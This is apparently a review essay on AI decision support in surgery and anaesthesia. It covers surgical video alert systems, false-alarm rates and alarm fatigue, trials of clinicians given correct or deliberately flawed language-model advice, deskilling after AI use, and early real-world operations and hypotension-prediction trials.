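| Task | Best model without training on this data | *SurgStream*, choosing when to reply | *SurgStream*, asked every 5 s | Trained Qwen3-VL, asked every 5 s |
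|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current scene | 55 | 84 | 86 | 82 |
| Past events | 30 | 64 | 59 | 52 |
| Timed answers | 2.7 | 23 | 27 | 22 |
| Alerts | 1.8 | 17 | 21 | 24 |

*SurgStream* could usually describe the current scene, but it rarely gave the right alert at the right time. The difficulty was in selecting what to report and when, not in processing speed, since it needed an average of only 0.53 seconds to process each second of video.

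Asking *SurgStream* for a response every five seconds worked better for timed answers and alerts than letting it choose when to respond. The schedule partly explains this result for alerts, because an alert about a new phase has a ten-second window, which always includes at least two of these requests. The best score for alerts came from Qwen3-VL, an ordinary vision-language model trained on the same operations without the special memory or response windows. Training on response windows alone nearly doubled the score for timed answers, from 11% to 20%, but left the score for alerts almost unchanged.

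All the models compared had only 4 to 13 billion parameters, so the scores below 3% don't show how the strongest general models would do. Replies also had to match a fixed vocabulary, which may have lowered the untrained models' scores. Finally, the alerts concerned the progress of the operation, such as reminders to fetch an instrument, and not danger. Delay matters more for warnings about danger, such as one about a duct, because a late warning could be useless.

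### Separating what is visible from when to alert

*SurgStreamer* has two parts. The first is a task-specific vision model that estimates every second which instruments and actions are visible and which phase the operation has reached. The second compares these estimates with the surgeon's request. It can use exact rules, under which an instrument has appeared after two consecutive seconds in view and has gone after three seconds out of view. For some kinds of request, the main version instead uses a small neural network whose inputs include how long the item has been present or absent.

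A language model translates the surgeon's request into a formal condition, but the main tests supplied the condition directly. Their results are therefore evidence about task-specific models, not about a language model's advice.

The main score, event-F1, combines missed events and false alerts:

event-F1 = 2 × correct alerts / (real events + all alerts)

If an instrument appears ten times and the system gives eight alerts, six of them correct, the score is 12/18, or 0.67. A perfect score is 1. To count as correct, an alert generally has to come within about two seconds of the event, or ten seconds for a new phase, and each event can count only once. Unlike simple accuracy, the score doesn't rise when the video has long uneventful stretches.

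The researchers set aside 12 operations before developing the system and fixed the scoring before looking at the recordings. The average event-F1 across 13 kinds of request was 0.598. It was 0.84 for the appearance of an instrument and 0.66 for the start of a phase, but only 0.41 for clipping or cutting the cystic duct or artery, the events that matter most for bile duct injury. Half of the correct alerts came within one second of the event and 90% within two. Some of the errors may reflect uncertainty about when an event begins, as agreement between two independent sets of labels for the same operations was only 0.55 to 0.89, depending on the instrument.

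The researchers also compared *SurgStreamer* with OneStreamer-4B, the small streaming model on which Ma and colleagues built *SurgStream*. On the same 75-second clips, *SurgStreamer* scored 0.677, the best OneStreamer version working from video alone scored 0.473, and a version that received *SurgStreamer*'s record as text scored 0.540. The video version was good at detecting when an instrument appeared but poor at detecting when it disappeared, and it never correctly reported a new phase. Without extra training, OneStreamer gave an alert in 89% of clips in which the instrument was visible throughout and nothing new had happened, compared with 16% for *SurgStreamer*.

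Its performance fell sharply in new hospitals. On nine operations from a collection recorded at three German centres, it scored 0.239. Retraining only the vision model on 21 other operations from that collection raised the score to 0.470. Different labelling also lowered the score, because the German labels marked an instrument as present as soon as its tip was visible. Before retraining, the score for the appearance of a grasper was 0.38 with a two-second tolerance and 0.64 with a thirty-second tolerance.

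A few labelled operations may not be enough to adapt the system. In an exploratory test of a lighter form of retraining, retraining on one labelled operation made the system perform worse than no retraining, and retraining on ten raised its score only to 0.327. A hospital might therefore need about twenty of its own operations labelled second by second before it could use such a system.

### How many false alarms to expect

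In Ma and colleagues' test set, the average operation lasted about 44 minutes. Suppose a system makes one decision a second for 45 minutes and correctly stays silent in 99.9% of the seconds when it should. The expected number of false alerts is:

45 × 60 × 0.001 = 2.7 per operation

If the errors were independent, 93% of operations would have at least one false alert. A specificity of 99% would produce 27 false alerts per operation, and 99.99% would produce about one every four operations.

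Real errors tend to cluster, because neighbouring frames look alike. Smoke that confuses a model for ten seconds may cause ten wrong decisions but only one alert, if the system reports each event once. But the calculation covers only one request. *SurgStreamer* gave 0.67 false alerts per hour for each request, so a surgeon with ten standing requests would get about five false alerts in a 45-minute operation.

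As with approvals of the critical view, the share of alerts that are wrong depends on how common the event is. If the event happened once in every operation and the system always detected it, there would be 2.7 false alerts for each true one, so 73% of alerts would be false. If it happened once in 50 operations, there would be 135 false alerts for each true one, so over 99% of alerts would be false, even if the system were very accurate when scored second by second.

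### Alarm fatigue

Operating rooms already have many alarms. *Alarm Fatigue and Patient Safety* (Ruskin and Bliss, 2019) cites a study that counted 8,975 alarms in 25 operations, an average of 359 per operation, or about 1.2 a minute. According to OpenAnesthesia's *Clinical alarms and alarm fatigue*, these were heart operations, and 80% of the alarms had no consequence for treatment. At the same rate, a 45-minute operation would have 54 alarms, so 2.7 false alerts would add only 5%. But a surgeon may have to stop, look again and make a judgment after a warning about anatomy, so it could be far more disruptive than another monitor tone.

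Alarm fatigue means that staff who get too many alarms respond to them more slowly or less often. Ruskin and Bliss describe how people come to distrust a device that often gives false alarms, and may then ignore similar devices too. This is more likely when the workload is high, as it is in most emergencies.

Frequent alarms can have little effect on how quickly staff respond to the ones they consider urgent. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 monitor alarms at three Swedish hospitals. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132 seconds. Responses to high-severity alarms slowed by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour, while responses to low-severity alarms slowed by a second for about every five. Staff may therefore keep responding quickly to AI warnings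 they regard as urgent, but mixing those warnings with routine reminders could slow them down. Confirming an alarm also doesn't show that anyone properly checked the patient.

Better alarm settings can help. Ruskin and Bliss cite a study in which briefly delaying alarms for minor, brief deviations cut false alarms by 74%. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue*, report less alarm fatigue and fewer alarm-related adverse outcomes in a recovery room after changes to alarm settings, training and working practices. They made many changes at once and compared results before and after, so the benefit of any single change is unclear.

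*SurgStreamer*'s rule that an instrument must be visible for two seconds works like a short alarm delay. That would be reasonable for a reminder, but the delay could matter if the surgeon is about to cut the wrong duct. Making a system less sensitive is more serious because it can lead to missed alarms, which Schmid, Goepfert and Reuter (2010), in *Patient monitoring alarms in the ICU and in the operating room*, consider unacceptable in life-threatening situations. A single threshold for every kind of alert would therefore be a poor choice.

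### One model or separate parts

An end-to-end model such as *SurgStream* can answer questions about anatomy, recall earlier events and draft a note of the operation. In principle, it could also respond to something nobody had listed in advance. A person can read its written memory, but cannot trace step by step why it did or did not give an alert.

Errors in *SurgStreamer* are easier to trace. In one test clip, the vision model wrongly detected scissors. When the false detection ended, the system treated this as the scissors disappearing and gave an alert 42 seconds too early. The request was for a single alert, so the system did not report the real disappearance. An engineer can see from the record that the vision model caused the error, but the surgeon would have received a wrong alert and then no alert when the scissors did disappear.

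Using rules that people can check loses little accuracy. On the 12 sealed operations, exact rules alone scored 0.570, compared with 0.598 for the main version. After retraining for the German centres, the rules scored 0.495 and the main version 0.470. The separate design also needs much less computing. It took about 10 milliseconds to process each second of video, and handling 100 requests instead of one added almost no time. OneStreamer took 340 to 740 milliseconds for a single request.

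The main disadvantage of *SurgStreamer* is its fixed vocabulary. It can monitor only listed instruments, actions and phases, which do not include bleeding. If a surgeon asks about something outside the list, the system never gives an alert. This prevents one kind of false alarm, but the surgeon may take the silence to mean that all is well. During development, the translation step also wrongly rejected 14 of 529 requests, and the system would have given no alerts for those either. A version for real operations should notify the surgeon immediately when it cannot carry out a request.

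The separate design may not keep its advantage in new hospitals. On clips from the German centres, without retraining on German data, one video-based version of OneStreamer scored 0.446 and *SurgStreamer* scored 0.363, though the difference could be due to chance. We also can't tell from the published scores whether *SurgStream* or *SurgStreamer* is better, because the scores cover different events and some of *SurgStream*'s alerts required predicting the next phase, which is harder than reporting one that has begun.

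For now, the best approach may be to use a language model for conversation and a separate vision model with explicit rules for alerts that must come on time. The rules would make errors easier to find, but they can't correct the vision model's mistakes in identifying anatomy. The evidence for this approach comes entirely from recordings, and in the *SurgStreamer* tests no surgeon wrote the requests or rated the alerts.

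## Experiments with clinicians who receive right and wrong advice

Advice affects a patient only if someone acts on it. To see how often clinicians follow good and bad advice, researchers give them advice and record what they do with it. Nearly all of these experiments took place outside the operating room, mostly with written cases or simulated patients. The experiments on mammograms, intensive-care doses and colonoscopy did not involve language models.

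### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most direct test of automation bias with a language model, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians who took part had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary reference sources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

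Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. The average score was 84.9% with the unchanged advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unchanged advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

Only three of the second group's six cases contained errors. If the scores are averages over all six cases, and the correct recommendations helped both groups equally, then the errors lowered scores on those three cases by about 28 points. The effect on physicians who read the bad advice may have been larger, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

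However, the trial had no group without AI, so some of the 28 points may reflect the absence of correct advice on the flawed cases rather than harm from the wrong advice.

### Mistakes doctors would have made anyway

A Spanish experiment came closer to separating the two. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with a patient simulated by GPT-4o. An assistant built on the same model listened in and suggested possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The doctors could see these suggestions only in a random selection of the consultations.

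When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it in 55.8% of consultations if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden. So doctors would probably have made about seven in ten of the shared mistakes without the assistant. The 17-point difference is an estimate of how often seeing a wrong suggestion misled the doctor, but it could be due to chance.

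The shared mistakes may have occurred partly because the assistant had only the conversation to work from. If the doctor didn't ask about a symptom, the assistant had no information about it either. A model that relies on an operating team's own account of events would have the same weakness, so its agreement with the team would be poor evidence that the team was right.

Overall, doctors diagnosed more accurately with the assistant. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer. The comparison gave the assistant an advantage, because the unassisted doctors were not allowed to look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

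### When correct advice helps

Simply giving doctors a language model does not reliably improve their decisions. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) reviews two randomised trials of GPT-4 on written cases. In the first, 50 physicians scored 76% on diagnosis with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second, 92 physicians made treatment decisions, and those with the model scored 6.5 points higher but took about two minutes longer per case, which is too long for an anaesthetist whose patient has stopped getting oxygen.

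Less experienced doctors seem to gain the most. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* tested a group of cooperating language models on decisions about acute stroke. With their help, the share of correct treatment decisions rose from 67% to 83% among junior specialists and from 60% to 85% among non-specialists. Expert specialists, who did better to begin with, did not improve significantly.

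Clinicians can also fail to use good advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a language model with real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, to work with or without the model. Among 9,347 patients, treatment failed within two weeks in 2.2% of those whose clinician had the model and 2.0% of the others. The difference was not significant after adjustment for clinic and clinician.

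Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had given its most serious kind of warning, and rated 92% of its outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. In 72% of cases, the experts considered the clinician's decision about the advice unjustified. Alarm fatigue might explain some of these decisions, but the trial did not test for it. A study that measures only over-reliance would miss cases in which clinicians disregard good advice.

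### How accurate advice has to be

Whether advice helps on average depends on how often it is wrong, how much the clinician gains when it is right and how much the clinician loses when it isn't. The Pakistani trial suggests a gap of about 28 points between right and wrong advice. Suppose that correct advice raises scores by 10 points compared with no advice, so that wrong advice lowers them by 18. If a share e of the advice is wrong, the average change is:

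(1 − e) × 10 − e × 18 = 10 − 28e

Advice then helps on average until 36% of it is wrong. If correct advice adds only 5 points, the limit falls to 18%, which is close to GPT-6 Astra's rate of serious errors over successive decisions in *AnesTRACE*. The two tests used different tasks, so the comparison is only a rough guide, but it shows why a model that would help a beginner could be useless to an expert, who has less to gain. Advice that helps on average can still include a fatal error.

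Wrong advice also reduces accuracy less among experts, though the drop is still large. The clearest figures come from a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. They gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With correct suggestions, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. With wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

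These falls are much larger than in Pakistan. A reader who has to choose a single rating can copy a suggestion, while the Pakistani physicians also had to give the evidence for and against each diagnosis, which may have helped them notice some of the errors.

### Simulated emergencies

High-fidelity simulators would be the natural place to test advice during a crisis, because teams can make mistakes there without harming anyone. Five searches covering PubMed's open-access articles, arXiv and the wider web found no simulator study in which a language model advised a team during an anaesthetic or surgical crisis. One may exist behind a paywall or under another description. The nearest evidence comes from diabetes, trauma teaching and intensive care.

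Monzani, Barra and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm*, asked 12 specialists in childhood diabetes to lead the treatment of a simulated child with diabetic ketoacidosis, using a GPT-4 chatbot equipped with current guidelines and a calculator. On a scale from −3 to +3, the specialists rated the chatbot +1.4 for novelty but −1.2 for efficiency and −1.1 for dependability. It could reproduce the guidelines correctly, but its long answers needed filtering and checking just when the specialists were busiest. Someone also had to enter the precise, up-to-date measurements it needed.

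A live connection to the monitors would remove much of that typing, but the team would still have to read and check the answers. The experiment had no comparison group and did not report treatment times, so it cannot show whether the chatbot delayed treatment.

*Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* (Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi, 2026) compared eight teams of medical students in Finland on 18 trauma scenarios, with four teams randomly given access to GPT-4o mini. All the teams managed the blocked airway and the tension pneumothorax (air trapped under pressure in the chest), and took about as long with the chatbot as without it. Averaged over the 18 scenarios, 83% of answers were correct with the chatbot and 93% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance.

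All four chatbot teams failed the same three scenarios. One of these, which all the other teams got right, was about when to open the chest after inserting a drain. The chatbot may have given every team the same poor answer, but the researchers did not keep the conversations, so nobody can check.

The chatbot also seemed to make the teams quieter. Students turned to the laptop or read its replies in silence, and often deferred to it without much discussion. Facilitators gave all four teams without the chatbot 5 out of 5 for teamwork, and gave the other teams 3, 3, 4 and 5. With so few teams this could be chance, and the facilitators knew which teams had the laptop. The students also used a small, free model and wrote to it in Finnish, which probably made its answers worse. The drop in discussion is still worrying, because an operating team relies on people saying aloud what they notice.

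*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed simulator study of unsafe advice, though researchers made up the doses instead of taking them from a language model. The study placed 38 doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw the supposed AI's doses, which were dangerously high or low for two of the patients.

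The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, and either stopped or sought a senior opinion on 92%. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones. These results are much better than in the mammogram experiment, but the unsafe doses were extreme. In a pilot of the cases, doctors agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time, according to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*. The participants also knew that nobody had yet tested the AI in real care, and they had as much time as they wanted. More of them would probably have accepted a plausible dose that was wrong for one particular patient.

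Studies of other tools show how researchers could run the missing surgical trial. *Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist Adherence* put 24 teams through simulated crises, including malignant hyperthermia, and measured whether they followed the vital steps. *Impact of an augmented reality-based decision support system* studied workload, leadership and teamwork during a simulated cardiac arrest in a child, as part of a trial that also timed the first dose of adrenaline. Researchers could compare a language model with a paper checklist in the same way, and plant errors in some of the model's advice.

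### Which effects of pressure have been tested

The experiments with language models have not isolated the effect of time, so they don't show whether people accept more bad advice when they have less time to check it. Festor and colleagues put no time pressure on their doctors, and everyone in the Pakistani trial had the same 75 minutes. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a machine more when its answer is harder to check. A shortage of time during surgery could have the same effect, but this is an inference.

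In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, a study of emergency doctors working without AI, the way a case was framed affected whether the doctors thought of a particular diagnosis, but time pressure did not. This supports the concern about anchoring, or holding on to the first plausible explanation. If a model's answer begins by attributing a fall in blood pressure to the anaesthetic, the team may look less hard for bleeding. None of these experiments tested that situation, but a wrong first explanation could do harm even when the team has time to think.

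Many people also worry that fluent, confident wording makes errors more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. A direct test would need to give clinicians the same wrong advice in both confident and hesitant wording. The Pakistani trial shows that physicians follow wrong advice from a language model, but it doesn't show that they do so because of the wording.

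There is better evidence that advice draws attention away from other things. Festor and colleagues tracked the gaze of 19 of their doctors, who looked at the AI screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe. They did not look significantly more at the monitor or the patient's chart, where they could have checked the advice. They had already examined the patient, so they may have seen no need to look again. But during an operation, the patient's readings may change while the clinician is looking at the advice.

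The mock nurse in that study tried three times to persuade each doctor to change their mind about one unsafe recommendation. Two doctors, both junior, switched from stopping it to accepting it. But juniors stopped unsafe advice on their own almost as often as seniors (79% compared with 83%), and they asked for a second opinion far more often (70% compared with 28%). Juniors may therefore be fairly safe when they can reach a senior, but may not be when they have only a chatbot and a persuasive colleague.

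Doctors don't always adopt what a model suggests. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that used a statistical classifier to compare notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not. The classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, so the doctors were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. This kind of comparison could still miss a few dangerous cases of copying.

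### Skill after the AI is switched off

Clinicians who use AI every day may also get worse at working without it. The evidence concerns task-specific models that mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI, they used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

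Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of patients examined without AI. The difference remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

Loss of skill is only one possible explanation, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or never use it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou also cites an experiment in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was marking growths. If that habit persists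 with the AI off, it could explain a real loss of skill.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the period, 26.7% during it and 27.2% after it. For inexperienced doctors the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and only the rise during AI use was significant after adjustment.

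These results are hard to square with a loss as large as the one in the Polish study, but the two studies measured different things. The Polish figure included adenomas smaller than 5 mm, and the number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change in that study. Doctors may have missed more small growths but no more large ones. Some of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors also performed fewer than 30 examinations after losing the AI.

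The colonoscopy studies concern skill at spotting growths, whereas a language model would take over some of the work of diagnosis. An anaesthetist who always reads the model's explanation first would get less practice at working out what is wrong with a patient, and that lack of practice might matter most when the system fails in an emergency. The colonoscopy studies are a reason to test whether using a language model weakens this skill, but they don't show that it does.

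### Remedies for over-reliance

The Pakistani physicians showed that training alone is not enough, so *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning helped. The researchers gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families.

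Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher. The true benefit is plausibly anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and because the physicians saw both signals together, the trial can't show which one helped. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to detect. If a model makes its own mistake, other models trained on similar text may make the same one, and the light would be green despite the error. Running three more models could also delay the answer too long for an emergency.

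Using other models as judges is probably still better than asking a model how sure it is, since the psychiatric triage chatbots were highly confident when they missed emergencies. Barone and colleagues describe an evaluation of four families of models in which stated confidence also tended to be too high. Checking whether a model gave consistent answers to a repeated question was sometimes a better guide, but a model can repeat a mistake.

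Another proposal is for clinicians to commit to a decision before they see the advice. All the doctors in Festor and colleagues' study did this, which may partly explain why they stopped most of the unsafe doses. But because none of them saw the advice first, the study can't show how much committing helped. The doctors still changed their prescription in 46% of cases after seeing the AI's. This approach would suit a planned pause in surgery, such as the one before clipping the cystic duct, but not a crisis in which the clinician is asking because they have no idea what is wrong.

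Showing the reasons or evidence behind advice has had disappointing results. In a study by Festor and colleagues, doctors looked at the AI's explanations no more when its doses were unsafe than when they were safe. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. A short extract from the monitor record might work better than a paragraph of reasoning, because a clinician can check a blood-pressure trend at a glance, but this would need its own trial.

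Doctors in the intensive-care simulator chose to ask a senior colleague for help, which raised the share of unsafe advice stopped or referred from 83% to 92%. This works only if a senior is free and the junior recognises the need for help. Barone and colleagues describe a study in which 40 first-year residents removed gallbladders from pigs. The quarter whom assessors marked lowest overestimated how well they had done, so some of those who most need a second opinion may not ask for one.

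Finally, a model could refuse when it lacks the information or knowledge to answer safely. Barone and colleagues tested 12 models on MetaMedQA, a set of medical questions that includes some with missing or unknown answers. They report that the models had substantial trouble recognising the limits of their knowledge, even those that answered ordinary questions well. Newer models may be better at this. The model would also have to refuse quickly and state what is missing, such as the latest blood loss, so that the team could supply it or stop waiting for an answer.

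## What has happened in real operations

Surgeons have mostly used task-specific models in real operations, usually in very small studies. Buchanan, Connor and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical computer vision for intraoperative decision-support*, reviewed ten years of research on AI that analyses video of general surgery. Only 13 of the 113 studies tested a system in real time during operations. Few reported how quickly the output appeared, how steady it was or what surgeons thought of it, all of which matter to a surgeon using the system while operating.

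### A pituitary operation in London

On 27 August 2026, University College London Hospitals announced what it called the first live brain operation with AI assistance. The patient, Rhys Hibbert, had an 11 mm tumour on his pituitary gland and was losing his sight. TechSpot's *For the first time, AI guides surgeons through a brain tumor operation* (2026) dates the operation to May.

The pituitary is a marble-sized gland at the base of the brain, close to the optic nerves and the carotid arteries, which supply the brain with blood. Surgeons usually reach it through the nose with an endoscope. An error of a millimetre there can cause blindness, a stroke or death (Iraola Iribarren, *World-first*, 2026).

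The AI was a task-specific vision model. It analysed the live video and highlighted critical structures, according to a University College London statement reproduced by Human Progress. The operating surgeon, Hani Marcus, co-wrote a fuller account published by the Pituitary Foundation, a patient charity. According to that account, the AI display was separate from the normal surgical video and off by default. Marcus turned it on with a foot pedal, saw the model's level of confidence in its outlines, and made every decision.

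The accounts differ on whom the display was for. According to the trial's registration, which Syfrah (2026) reproduces, the team planned to show the output on tablets to trainee surgeons and nurses "rather than the lead surgeon", to help them follow the operation. The team's paper, *Computer Vision for Real-Time Anatomical Navigation in Neurosurgery*, describes the system as an educational aid on a second monitor. The university's statement says the system helped the team make more precise decisions. If the lead surgeon rarely looked at the display, the operation shows that a hospital can install such a system safely, but it shows little about what happens when a surgeon relies on one.

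The paper covers six patients. The system worked in four operations and failed before the other two, both times because of the same rebooting fault. The engineers improved it between cases, for example by adding outlines of the carotid arteries. Injuring one of these arteries is among the worst things that can go wrong, and the display may not yet have outlined them if Hibbert's operation was the first in the series.

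The team found no complications due to the AI and no significant distraction of the surgeon. Four operations are far too few to establish safety. Even if a system caused a complication in half of all operations, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing none in four. The Pituitary Foundation's account, written in September, mentions six successful uses instead of four. That figure may include later operations, or it may include the two failures by mistake.

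Hibbert's sight improved greatly, but removing a tumour that presses on the optic nerves can have that effect without any AI. The charity brainstrust also points out that one case cannot show that the AI caused the result. Across the early study, hormone results and time in hospital were much the same as for previous patients.

The claim that the London system was first is also too broad. *First-in-human, real-time artificial intelligence assisted cerebral aneurysm coiling* describes AI that gave live alerts about device movement while doctors treated bulging arteries in the brain. The London system seems to be the first to outline anatomy on live video in neurosurgery.

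The best evidence that the AI might help comes from a simulator. In *Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery*, 19 neurosurgeons removed simulated tumours with and without the AI, in random order and at least two weeks apart. They averaged 19.8 for surgical technique with the AI and 17.3 without it. They also reported a higher workload with the AI, which could be a problem when a real operation is going badly.

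The researchers concluded that trainees benefited while the experts' performance stayed high and stable. But judging by the published averages, the four experts also improved, by about 2 points compared with 2.6 for the 15 trainees. Four experts are too few to show whether experience affects the amount of improvement.

The next stage of the London trial will include 20 to 30 patients and no comparison group, so it can't show whether the AI prevents injuries. It may uncover more faults like the rebooting one.

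### Overlays and reminders in gallbladder removal

SurgFlow is a set of task-specific models that recognise the phase of a gallbladder operation, the instruments, the anatomy and the critical view of safety. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Assistance for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues, 2022) describes its use during three operations in Strasbourg in November 2021. It processed about 60 frames a second without a malfunction, and all three patients went home the same day without complications.

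The researchers ran the models on a secondary video signal and didn't show the surgeons the predictions, so that a fault could not affect the patients. This was a sensible precaution for a first test, but it means that the patients' good recovery isn't evidence for or against the AI. The team also judged the predictions by eye and didn't report a measured accuracy. In BJS Academy's *AI assistance in the operating room*, the researchers wrote that they needed to understand better how to fit predictions into surgeons' work before recommending clinical use.

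A Toronto trial goes further by showing the surgeon the output of two task-specific models, which Syfrah describes. GoNoGoNet colours the video green where it is safe to cut and red where it isn't. DeepCVS gives text feedback on the three conditions of the critical view. The surgeon can switch between the models or turn them off.

In TrialX, 10 surgeons or advanced trainees are due to operate on 50 patients at two hospitals. The researchers will randomly assign the surgeons, not the patients, to work with or without the AI, and measure whether they reach safety milestones such as the critical view. With so few surgeons, one or two unusually careful ones in either group could produce a difference unrelated to the AI.

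The trial is also much too small to measure bile duct injuries, which are so rare that the chance of at least one among 50 patients is only 11%.

DecenTrialz's *Smart Intraoperative Reminder to Implement Safety Principles in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* lists a trial in Strasbourg, now recruiting, of a simpler tool: a live reminder to obtain the critical view. Reminders may be a safer first use of an imperfect model, because an unnecessary one delays the surgeon by a few seconds, while a green zone in the wrong place could encourage a dangerous cut.

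Surgeons have also begun using overlays in other operations. LNWH's *Eureka moment for surgeon*, a hospital news item, describes a bowel resection on a woman in her sixties at St Mark's Hospital in London. Eureka, another task-specific model, coloured nerves and connective tissue on the live video. The surgeon compared it to having an "extra arm". The hospital says the system reduces the risk of accidental injury, but a single operation without a comparison can't show that.

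### Predicting low blood pressure

Researchers have tested blood-pressure prediction much more thoroughly, in randomised trials with more than a thousand patients in total. The best-known product, the Hypotension Prediction Index, is a task-specific model that analyses the pulse waveform from an artery and gives a number from 0 to 100. A high number is a warning that the average pressure will probably fall below 65 mmHg within minutes. The anaesthetist then decides whether to give fluid, give a drug or wait.

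The first trial to attract wide attention was HYPE, which Wijnberge and colleagues published in 2020. They randomly assigned 68 patients in Amsterdam to usual care or to care with the index and a guide to treatment. Patients had low blood pressure for a median of 8 minutes with the index and 33 minutes without it.

A trial of 214 patients by Maheshwari and colleagues in the same year found no difference in low blood pressure. The anaesthetists did not respond to about half of the alerts, which may partly explain the result. HYPE tested the index together with instructions for responding to warnings, and those instructions could account for some of HYPE's success.

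Neither trial was large enough to show whether patients recovered better. In 2025 Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues reported a trial of 917 older or sicker patients having abdominal surgery in Spain. Moderate or severe kidney injury, which low blood pressure can cause, occurred in 6.1% of patients treated with the index and 7.0% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it is not good evidence of a benefit, though with only about 60 kidney injuries in total the trial could have missed a modest one.

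Limiting low blood pressure might not improve recovery, for several possible reasons. A short, mild drop may do little damage. Low pressure may also be partly a sign of how ill the patient is, in which case raising it doesn't remove the underlying danger. And a drug that narrows the blood vessels can raise the pressure without sending more blood to the kidneys.

Researchers also disagree about how much the index predicts. Enevoldsen and Vistisen argued in 2022 that its developers had selected their data in a way that made it look better than it was. If the index mostly reflects current blood pressure, an ordinary alarm set slightly above 65 mmHg might work about as well. A fair test of any AI adviser, including a language model, should therefore compare it with the simplest alternative as well as with usual care.

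### Language models in and around the operating room

Surgeons have used language models in live operations mainly to control displays. Javaheri and colleagues, for example, used a voice-controlled headset during a pancreatic operation. Park, Gu and colleagues' voice assistant has a similar purpose. An error in such a system might bring up the wrong scan, which the surgeon would probably notice, whereas bad treatment advice can be much harder to spot.

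In a prospective study at Stanford, a language model helped with a real clinical decision before surgery. It read patients' records and recommended which patients should have shared care, in which a hospital physician helps the surgical team manage other illnesses such as diabetes or heart failure. Physicians reviewed its recommendations.

Using a language model to select patients is promising because there is time to check its answer and it works from existing records. If it wrongly recommends a healthy patient, the physician can decline. Wrongly leaving out a patient is a greater concern, unless someone also checks the patients it did not select. The study doesn't show how well a language model would advise a team whose patient is bleeding.

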